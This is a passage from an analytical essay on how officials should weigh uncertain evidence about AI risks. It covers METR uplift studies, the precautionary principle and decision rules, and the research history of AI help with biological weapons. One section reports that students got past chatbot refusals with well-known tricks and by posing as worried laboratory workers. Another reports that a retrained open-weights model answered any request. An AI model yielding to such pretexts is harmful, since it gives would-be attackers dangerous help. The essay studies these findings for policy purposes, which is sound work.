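Some readers missed this warning. In April, Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* of posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review from August, made the opposite mistake, reporting that the update left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". That estimate had gone from a slowdown to a speedup of almost the same size.

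The trial had become hard to repeat because it needed people to work without AI, and fewer were willing to. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Timing the work had become difficult too. Developers often started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours each task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, for example by writing more tests or documentation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the method as "now unreliable".

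Studies that compare people working with and without AI get harder to run as AI improves, because participants lose more by giving it up. Human baselines for long tasks are also hard to obtain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Officials who put off a study may therefore find that nobody can run it later. If a comparison with people working without AI is likely to matter, someone should run it while enough people are still willing to work that way.

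### What researchers have measured since

METR has since tried methods that don't require people to give up AI. An analysis in its *Notes* used 5,305 records of METR staff working with an AI coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

In early 2026 METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. Because people may use AI for quick jobs that hardly matter, METR also asked questions about how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the gains are quite so large, partly because participants in its first trial overestimated how much AI helped them. METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains. The first trial's 19% slowdown was out of date by then, but its finding that people overrate AI's help was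 still useful for judging the survey.

Another approach is to study the pace of a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

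METR's newest method gives every participant AI but varies the model. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI, so developers have less reason to refuse to take part. But this design cannot show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

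A Harvard paper from the same month suggests that a better model may make less difference in everyday work. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the paper, developers went back to an older model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, when a US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and the rate at which projects accepted their work barely changed. Both results may be right. Projects usually accept work only after someone has reviewed it, so faster programming need not mean more accepted work. Opus 4.8 is also a later model than the one in METR's pilot.

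### Irreversible choices

Whether to wait also depends on which mistakes an official can undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it, when development cannot be reversed. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has an additional benefit, called option value, because it leaves both choices open. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. A planner who only compares today's average costs and benefits ignores option value and makes irreversible choices too readily.

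In the running example, the 20 spent on the safeguard can't be recovered, even if the danger turns out not to exist. If no harm would happen during the study, the option value of waiting is 6.4, the same as the value of the study. An official could then be right to wait, even though acting now is better than never acting.

This argument appeals to people who worry about premature regulation, because companies cannot recover the money they spend complying with a law, and those that benefit from it will resist its repeal. But harm can be irreversible too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded, and deaths are even less reversible. Option value favours keeping choices open, but an official who waits while irreversible harm happens also loses choices. The argument clearly favours delay in Arrow and Fisher's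 example because waiting does no damage there.

Setting interest rates is close to that ideal case. In the same speech, Barr called it prudent to hold rates steady and "take the time necessary to assess conditions as they evolve". New figures on jobs and prices arrive every month, and the Federal Reserve can change rates at a later meeting if it has waited too long. Officials who deal with AI usually get new evidence less often, and may not be able to undo the effects of a delay.

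### A provisional safeguard with a study alongside

An official can also add a safeguard provisionally, run the study while the safeguard is in force, and then decide whether to keep it. This can prevent harm during the study without committing the government permanently.

Whether it is the best course depends on how much of the safeguard's cost comes up front. Suppose the harm is spread evenly over a period and the 80% study takes the first quarter of it. The safeguard costs 20 over the whole period, and any running costs are also spread evenly. The average total costs, including harm, are:

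| Course | Only running costs | Half the cost up front | All the cost up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent safeguard now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Provisional safeguard during the study | 15.2 | 19.9 | 20 |
| No safeguard until the study ends | 17.7 | 18.7 | 19.6 |

If the safeguard has only running costs, the provisional course is clearly best. The safeguard costs 5 during the study but avoids an expected harm of 7.5, and the official can remove it if the result is reassuring. A filter that blocks some requests to a model might be like this, if the company can easily switch it off. If half the cost comes up front, waiting becomes the best course, because the official avoids that cost altogether when the study finds no danger. If the whole cost comes up front, removing the safeguard later saves nothing, so a provisional safeguard is no better than a permanent one.

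The case for the provisional course also depends on the government dropping the safeguard after a reassuring result. If it failed to do so half the time, the average cost in the first column would rise from 15.2 to 17.6, and the advantage over waiting would almost disappear. An expiry date makes this failure less likely because the safeguard ends unless officials renew it.

The researchers need access to the model without the safeguard, or the study may not show whether the capability exists. They had this access in the biology trial, where the models ran without their usual filters. A period without incidents while the safeguard is in place proves little, since it might mean that the safeguard works or that there was never any danger.

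Provisional safeguards need studies that are cheap to repeat, because a reassuring result about one model may not apply to the next. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of about 50 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person without AI. Whenever a new model came out, researchers would pay engineers to do the tasks with its help. This would cost roughly $10,000 per model if the tasks took an hour each on average, and perhaps ten times as much for experts in fields such as cybersecurity. Errors in these time estimates would matter less than usual, because officials would mainly compare each new model with the last. They would then have a recent result each time the safeguard came up for renewal.

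## When do the stakes justify acting before the evidence is good?

The official in the running example adds a safeguard once the chance of danger passes 20%, so they will often add safeguards against dangers that don't exist. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the seriousness of a mistake should determine how much evidence is enough, and who should make that judgement.

### Who sets the standard of evidence?

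Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgments because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

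Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them. It would be better to tell both how probable it is that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

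Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report a probability, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which takes the same kind of judgement. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to "accept" that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his own view.

Heather Douglas later defended Rudner with a more practical argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She describes a study of dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and that regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven experts convened at the paper industry's request settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classing every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, while classing them all as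 cancer makes it look more dangerous. These choices are already in the data when someone calculates a probability, so the doctor and the vet cannot undo them.

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues used the customary 5% rate of false alarms, which gave it a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, accepting a 20% rate would have cut that chance to under 40%. An official who fears a missed danger more than a needless precaution might prefer the 20% rate.

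Douglas is right that researchers cannot leave every value judgement to officials, but Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth aiming for. Researchers can report how they treated the doubtful cases and how treating them differently would have changed the result.

### The threshold for acting

Once officials have a probability, they can work out whether it is high enough. Suppose a danger is real with probability p, and a measure that costs C would prevent a loss of L. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the loss is C for certain. The measure is therefore worth taking if p × L is greater than C, or

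p > C / L

If the cost is 20 and the loss is 100, the threshold is 20%. This rule is for choosing between acting now and never acting, so an official who could wait for a study also needs the calculations from the previous section.

Few measures work perfectly. If a measure with cost C prevents only a share e of the loss L, the probability of harm needed to justify it rises from C / L to C / (e × L). For a loss of 100, a safeguard that costs 20 and stops half the harm is worth adding only if that probability is above 40%. If the safeguard stops only a fifth of the harm, it breaks even only when the harm is otherwise certain.

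The same study can justify a cheap measure and not a costly one. Suppose an official starts with a 4% belief in the danger, which would cause a loss of 100. The table gives the likelihood ratio that a study would need to bring the official up to each threshold:

| Cost of the measure | Threshold if it prevents all the harm | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold if it prevents half the harm | Likelihood ratio needed |
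|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.3 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 20% | 6 | 40% | 16 |
| 50 | 50% | 24 | 100% | No study is enough |

A ratio of 1.34, like that of the study that was 70% likely to be broken, is just enough to justify the cheapest measure in the table if that measure works perfectly, but it isn't enough for any of the others. Even the sound version of that study, with a ratio of 4.5, would not justify spending 20. Two officials can therefore agree about how good a study is and still reasonably disagree about whether to act on it, because they are considering different measures.

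Many people would act below the threshold. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) describes a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The risk costs $19.80 on average, slightly less than the certain loss, but most people would rather pay the $20. People make the same kind of choice when they buy insurance.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes this dislike of risk from a dislike of ambiguity, which leads people to decide pessimistically when they cannot put a precise probability on an outcome. The distinction matters for AI policy because a government that dislikes risk gives the worst outcomes extra weight but still needs probabilities, while one that dislikes ambiguity needs a rule for deciding without them.

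### The precautionary principle

The best-known candidate for such a rule is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that began in environmental policy. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This means only that officials need not wait until p reaches 100%.

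Sunstein calls the weak version a useful truism, because some people demand certainty. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that their country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure there was a problem. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation.

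Strong versions of the precautionary principle go much further. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials and activists wrote in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. A conference on Europe's seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is grounds for stopping an activity. In Sunstein's account, the strong principle requires regulating anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the rules, so C hardly matters.

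Sunstein objects that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but denies them good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. When the US government proposed a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five to 112 a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and leave people to dig wells with even more arsenic in them. If any possible risk to health is enough to forbid a course of action, the principle forbids both the stricter limit and the old one.

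AI safeguards have the same problem, since a filter that stops a would-be attacker may also stop someone working on a vaccine. The threshold rule can account for this if side effects are included in the cost. If the safeguard that costs 20 also causes an expected harm of 10, its threshold rises from 20% to 30%.

Defenders of the precautionary principle think Sunstein attacks a version that few people hold. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, treats the strong principle as a burden of proof on companies, which must research the risks of what they sell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This answers the objection that the principle leads to paralysis, but only when one risk is much larger than the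 other. When both courses might do severe harm, officials still need a way to choose.

### Worst cases and regrets

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes using worst-case reasoning only under strict conditions. Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is far too cautious as a general rule. Gardiner (2004) limits it to cases in which people have no trustworthy probabilities, care little about what they might gain from the risk, and face outcomes they cannot accept. He later added that the threat must be realistic.

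Gardiner argues that climate change meets these conditions. Some of its possible effects are catastrophic, the probability of abrupt change is unknown, and stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production, which he considers small compared with a catastrophe. Whether AI meets them depends largely on which precaution is being considered. Someone might care little about the convenience lost if a narrow filter were imposed, but a great deal about the medical research lost in a general halt.

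Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision easy. Almost any sensible rule will recommend a measure that sacrifices little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so the example doesn't help with harder choices. *There is no core to precaution* argues instead that a varied set of practices in navigation fits our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule does.

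Minimax regret is another rule that works without probabilities. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the running example, an official who adds the safeguard has no regret if the danger is real and a regret of 20 if it isn't. An official who does nothing has a regret of 80 if the danger is real, because the loss is 100 when it could have been 20. The safeguard is therefore the better choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is smaller. It is also the better choice under maximin, because the worst loss is 20 with the safeguard and 100 without it.

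If the safeguard costs 60, the two rules lead to different choices. Under maximin, using the safeguard is still better, because the worst loss is 60 with it and 100 without it. Under minimax regret, it is better to go without, because the largest regret is now 60 with the safeguard and only 40 without it.

With only these two possibilities, minimax regret favours a safeguard that costs less than half the loss, as the threshold rule would for someone who thought the danger 50% likely. Maximin favours any safeguard that costs less than the whole loss, as if the danger were certain. Both rules therefore imply a probability without stating it. Jeffrey made a similar point about worst-case reasoning in statistics, which he called "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism".

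Maximin can also turn against precaution. Suppose the safeguard costs 20 again, but there is some chance that it will fail against a real danger:

| Option | Danger real, safeguard works | Danger real, safeguard fails | No danger | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguard | 20 | 120 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

Maximin now recommends doing nothing, however small the chance of failure, because paying for a safeguard that fails is the worst outcome. Since most safeguards for AI might fail, maximin is a poor guide to them. Minimax regret still recommends the safeguard, which is more sensible. But it would give the same answer whether the danger was 1% or 90% likely, so it ignores whatever the official has learned about that likelihood from a study.

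Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, which combines two tests, consistency and efficiency. A measure is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it does not also forbid it. If several measures are consistent, the efficient choice is the least costly one.

Suppose a government adopts the rule "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity could kill thousands of people, restrict it", and has such evidence about AI help with dangerous viruses. A ban on all biology questions might fail the consistency test if there is similar evidence that it would delay treatments that save thousands. A filter for a narrow set of questions about viruses would probably pass.

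This approach avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes and doesn't require exact probabilities. But it depends on what counts as "some scientific evidence", and opponents of a measure can usually find a study of its side effects, so officials still have to judge how good those studies are.

### Can anyone estimate the probability of catastrophe?

The threshold rule is of little use if nobody can estimate p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can do so for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Researchers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but they have no comparable theory for AI. Estimates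 of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ enormously.

Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median professional-level forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

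Forecasters' track records cannot show whether they estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing which forecaster was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

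They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number nobody can explain is not one. They think governments should reject policies that only make sense if the risk is high, above all restrictions on AI development, which they believe would probably increase the risk.

Englander, a reader of the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it either. This is a good objection to that particular claim, whose defense Narayanan and Kapoor left for a later essay.

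Officials also cannot avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. An official who rejects a fully effective measure because of its cost, when the measure would be justified at any risk above 1%, is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those who want a restriction should have to prove their case, and they say that the burden of evidence is asymmetric. For that reason, they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside reasons for underestimating it. Sachs instead puts the burden on the companies. A study cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whom to protect from a mistake.

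Unreliable estimates can still be enough for some decisions. Both medians from the tournament would justify a fully effective measure with a threshold of 0.1%, and neither would justify one with a threshold of 20%. The disagreement matters most for thresholds in between, such as 1%, where the experts' median would justify acting but the forecasters' would not. This reasoning assumes that the true risk is somewhere near the forecasters' range. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that assumption, because they suspect that all these estimates are too high.

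A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a probability of doom does not show how much any policy would change it. The threshold rule depends on p multiplied by e, the share of the harm that the measure prevents, so a government could not determine from even a perfect estimate of p which measures work.

The argument applies much less to capability studies than to forecasts of extinction. The biology trial had a control group and a confidence interval, and other researchers could repeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour studies of how AI changes the way people work. An official considering a filter for biology questions needs to know how much a model helps novices, which a trial can measure. But the official must also estimate, mostly by judgement, how many people would try to build a weapon and how many might die.

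### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The threshold C / L shrinks as the loss grows. Suppose a government values a human life at $10 million. The deaths of eight billion people would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A measure that costs $20 billion would be worth taking if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in four million. If the government also counts everyone who might live in the future, almost any cost seems justified.

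Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. One problem with this reasoning is that no evidence can show whether a measure changes the risk by one in four million. Stopping AI development in one country might make extinction slightly less likely, or slightly more likely by leaving the field to less careful developers. If the second effect were larger by one in four million, then by the same calculation the measure would be wrong. Multiplying by a vast loss doesn't help us decide when nobody knows whether a measure raises or lowers the risk.

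For this reason, officials should ask for some evidence that a danger is real and that the measure would reduce it before they multiply any probability by a vast loss. Gardiner's condition that the threat be realistic has a similar purpose.

But the comparison with Pascal does not refute worries about AI in general. A risk of 3%, or even 0.38%, is not tiny, and people routinely insure against less likely losses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would call for drastic policies, which is why it matters to them that such figures have no sound basis.

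### Measures that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they called their general approach resilience, meaning that society should get better at withstanding and repairing harm instead of relying on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. For example, finding and fixing flaws in important software protects people against attackers whether or not they use AI.

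Such benefits reduce the cost in the threshold rule. If a measure costs 20 but has other benefits worth 18, its net cost is 2, and the threshold for a loss of 100 falls from 20% to 2%. If the other benefits cover the whole cost, the measure is worth taking however unlikely the loss is, so the dispute over forecasts no longer matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea in climate policy, where Chisholm and Clarke favour measures that also solve local environmental problems.

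Englander accepts that governments should adopt policies of this kind, but asks whether they should also adopt policies that help if the risk is high. Suppose a resilience measure pays for itself and prevents a tenth of the loss of 100, while the safeguard costs 20 and prevents all of it. If the government can have only one, the resilience measure is better when the chance of danger is below about 22%, and the safeguard is better above that. At 50%, choosing the resilience measure would cost the government 25 more on average than choosing the safeguard.

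Resilience helps least against harm that nobody can repair. A hospital that prepares for a cyberattack can restore its computers sooner, but preparing for a pandemic won't bring back the people who die before a vaccine is ready. The case for acting on weak evidence is stronger when the aim is to prevent irreparable harm, provided the measure is cheap and easy to reverse. Several AI developers attempted this kind of prevention in 2025 when they added safeguards against biological weapons.

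## Did weak early studies of AI and biological weapons mislead policy?

Members of Congress introduced bills on AI and biological weapons before anyone had published a controlled study of the subject. Some of their earliest evidence came from a 2023 MIT class. Researchers have since run much better studies, so we can ask what a careful official should have believed and done at each stage.

### The classroom exercise

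Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe the class in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* ("Dual-use" biology can serve both medicine and weapons.) Three groups of three or four people with no technical background in the life sciences spent an hour asking chatbots such as GPT-4 how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that experts also consider threatening, pointed to published laboratory methods and explained how scientists obtain materials. Two groups got around occasional refusals with well-known tricks, while the third posed as people worried about laboratory accidents and received no refusals.

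Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists credibly identify such agents. But they also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic, and described their work as a qualitative exercise without detailed records.

The exercise had no group that used only a search engine, so it provided almost no evidence about whether chatbots add to what a novice can find online. The chatbots would probably have produced much the same answers whether or not a search engine could. The exercise was much better evidence that chatbots' refusals in 2023 were easy to get round, because a few successes are enough to show that.

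A careful official in mid-2023 should have stopped relying on chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, kept roughly the same belief about how much they help an attacker, and asked for a study with a comparison group. Soice and colleagues also recommended that companies screen all orders for synthetic DNA, which was sensible because screening would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI.

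### How the exercise reached Congress

On 18 July 2023 Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills. One would have required the US health department to assess how AI might help people develop biological and chemical weapons, and the other a strategy for dealing with such threats. Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw sponsored the first in the House, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

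Budd's press release, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, cited the MIT exercise as a study showing that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses". The students had only asked questions for an hour and had not developed anything. Markey's release, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), mentioned only "increasing warnings", not the exercise.

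The press exaggerated further. *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*, a September 2023 Roll Call article republished by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, reported that the students had shown they "could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour", although Soice and colleagues had written almost the opposite.

Congress also heard evidence that nobody outside Anthropic could examine. A week after the bills, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons (Reuters, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, 2023). He was drawing on a study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. He said that AI systems at the time filled in some of the difficult steps "incompletely and unreliably", but he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them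 within two to three years.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to test their most advanced models for biological weapons risks and report the results to the government. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". OpenAI and the research organisation RAND had already raised similar concerns by then, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, so the order should not be attributed to one class at MIT.

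Congress never passed the risk assessment bill, which the policy database AGORA lists as defunct. But Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025. Two controlled studies had come out by then, but Budd's new release, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), mentioned neither and repeated the sentence about the MIT exercise. The release from Markey's office, *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, now included the sentence too. Both of Budd's releases date a 2022 study of toxic chemicals to 2019, so his staff probably copied the paragraph without checking the studies.

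The exercise was a poor argument for these bills, but the bills were reasonable. Even a small chance of danger justifies an assessment, because an assessment costs very little compared with a pandemic.

### The study of released weights

Restricting the release of model weights, a policy with greater downsides, was also under discussion. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and change it. Later in 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the classroom exercise, tested the possible consequences in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*.

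The researchers recruited 17 people, from beginners to graduate students in biology, and gave them the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version that outsiders had retrained to answer everything. The participants pretended to be terrorists who wanted a virus from a past pandemic. The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the retrained version almost always tried to help.

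The researchers scored participants against a private checklist. None found everything they would have needed in the one to three hours they had, although one came close. When participants missed something, the researchers asked the retrained model about it themselves and found it could answer. This shows what the model could tell someone who already knew what to ask, but not what a novice would learn from it.

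The comparison between the two versions was good evidence that safety training offers little protection once the weights are public. The retrained version cost about $200 to create. But the study again lacked a group with only a search engine, so it could not show that either version made a weapon easier to build. Gopal and colleagues nevertheless proposed that developers who release weights should be legally liable for catastrophic misuse.

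### The missing comparison with internet search

In late 2023 the essay *Propaganda or Science* examined the evidence behind such proposals by following up the citations on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI paper, which argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly.

The essay sets two tests for this kind of evidence. It must show that AI provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lacking that information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in something else, such as laboratory work, a chatbot that provides all the necessary information removes at most the remaining 0.1%.

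The MIT exercise had no search-only group, so it could not meet the first test. At least four policy documents still cited it, and some of them also cited each other, so an official who counted citations would have mistaken one piece of evidence for several. The best evidence the essay found came from Anthropic, but the company had published only its conclusions.

The essay's most serious charge is that none of the published experiments could have found that open models were safe. If so, their results all have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they are not evidence either way. The essay also points out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, had funded most of the organisations involved. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but it is a good reason to insist on experiments that could have contradicted the funder's view.

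Readers of the essay replied that the policy paper had a footnote stating that it did not propose banning existing models. One of the researchers on the Llama 2 study agreed that a search-only group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the study did not show that current open models raised the risk. But this researcher stood by the warning about future models, arguing that a chatbot is more like a cheap expert tutor than a library. The essay's author doubted that tutoring in weapons would help much more than tutoring in ordinary biology, which any chatbot can provide. Others thought the main obstacle was a lack of practical skills that no text could teach.

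Experiments could answer these questions. Until someone ran the experiments, officials had good reason to fund them and little reason to restrict open models, since a ban would have hindered medical research and much other work. The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar position in July 2024, when it advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks.

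### Two controlled studies

RAND had already compared people with and without AI in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two teams each had the internet and one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

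Eight experts in biology or security then rated each plan's feasibility from one to nine. The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational ratings, so a plan that was strong on biology but impractical to carry out scored low. For example, a plan rated nine for biology and one for operations got a three, while an ordinary average would have given it a five.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the plans written with and without AI, but their study was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large difference. By a rough calculation, with four teams in one group and eight in the other, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average AI-assisted team outscored about 95% of the teams without AI. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the teams' members probably mattered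 much more than access to a chatbot.

The scores were more informative than the comparison. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* points out that every plan scored between "untenable" and "problematic", so the chatbots of 2023 had not given any of the teams a workable plan.

RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state groups. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this may have been an overstatement, because RAND's study had tested only planning.

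OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), came out the same month. Half of its 100 participants were biologists with doctorates, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. The participants then answered questions on five stages of making a biological threat. Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 graded the answers.

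GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

### The dispute over OpenAI's result

The claim about significance depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, for 50 comparisons in total. Even if GPT-4 were useless, 50 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three apparent effects. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so with 50 tests the threshold for each would be 0.1%. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested that alone, without the correction.

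Gary Marcus thought OpenAI had explained away a worrying result. He noted that nine out of ten comparisons pointed in the same direction, and that on one task four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. He also objected that each participant worked alone and had little time, whereas real attackers could work together and learn from their mistakes.

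Neither reading is quite right. A gap of four to one in groups of 25 would arise by chance about one time in six, and researchers can't choose total accuracy as the main measure after seeing the results. But the Bonferroni correction is too strict when measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness do, and it makes real effects easy to miss. An effect with an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level would have only about a 27% chance at the 0.1% level.

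A result that fails such a strict test should change an official's view very little. An official who thought an effect of that size was 50% likely, and then learned only that the result was "not significant", should lower that probability to about 42%. The estimated gains, which suggest a small benefit, are more useful than knowing whether the result was significant. OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger could be much more harmful than a false alarm, which is a good argument against the test it used.

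Marcus also argued that even a tiny effect could be disastrous in this field, and that a reassuring result for GPT-4 would be no evidence about GPT-5. Both points are fair, but neither depends on the study. They are reasons to take inexpensive precautions and to test each new model.

In early 2024, an official should have believed that chatbots gave at most modest help with finding information and writing plans. Nobody had yet tested whether they helped anyone in a laboratory. OpenAI's researchers had been surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, which suggested that something other than a lack of information was holding attackers back.

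### Acting because tests could not rule out the danger

Experts still disagreed a year later. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a research review from December 2024, concluded that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk from current models. In 2025 RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion to RAND's earlier study. It argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users. Examples show what a model can explain, but not how much more it helps than other sources do.

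The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, looked more like evidence about practical skill. It has 322 questions, many with images, about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

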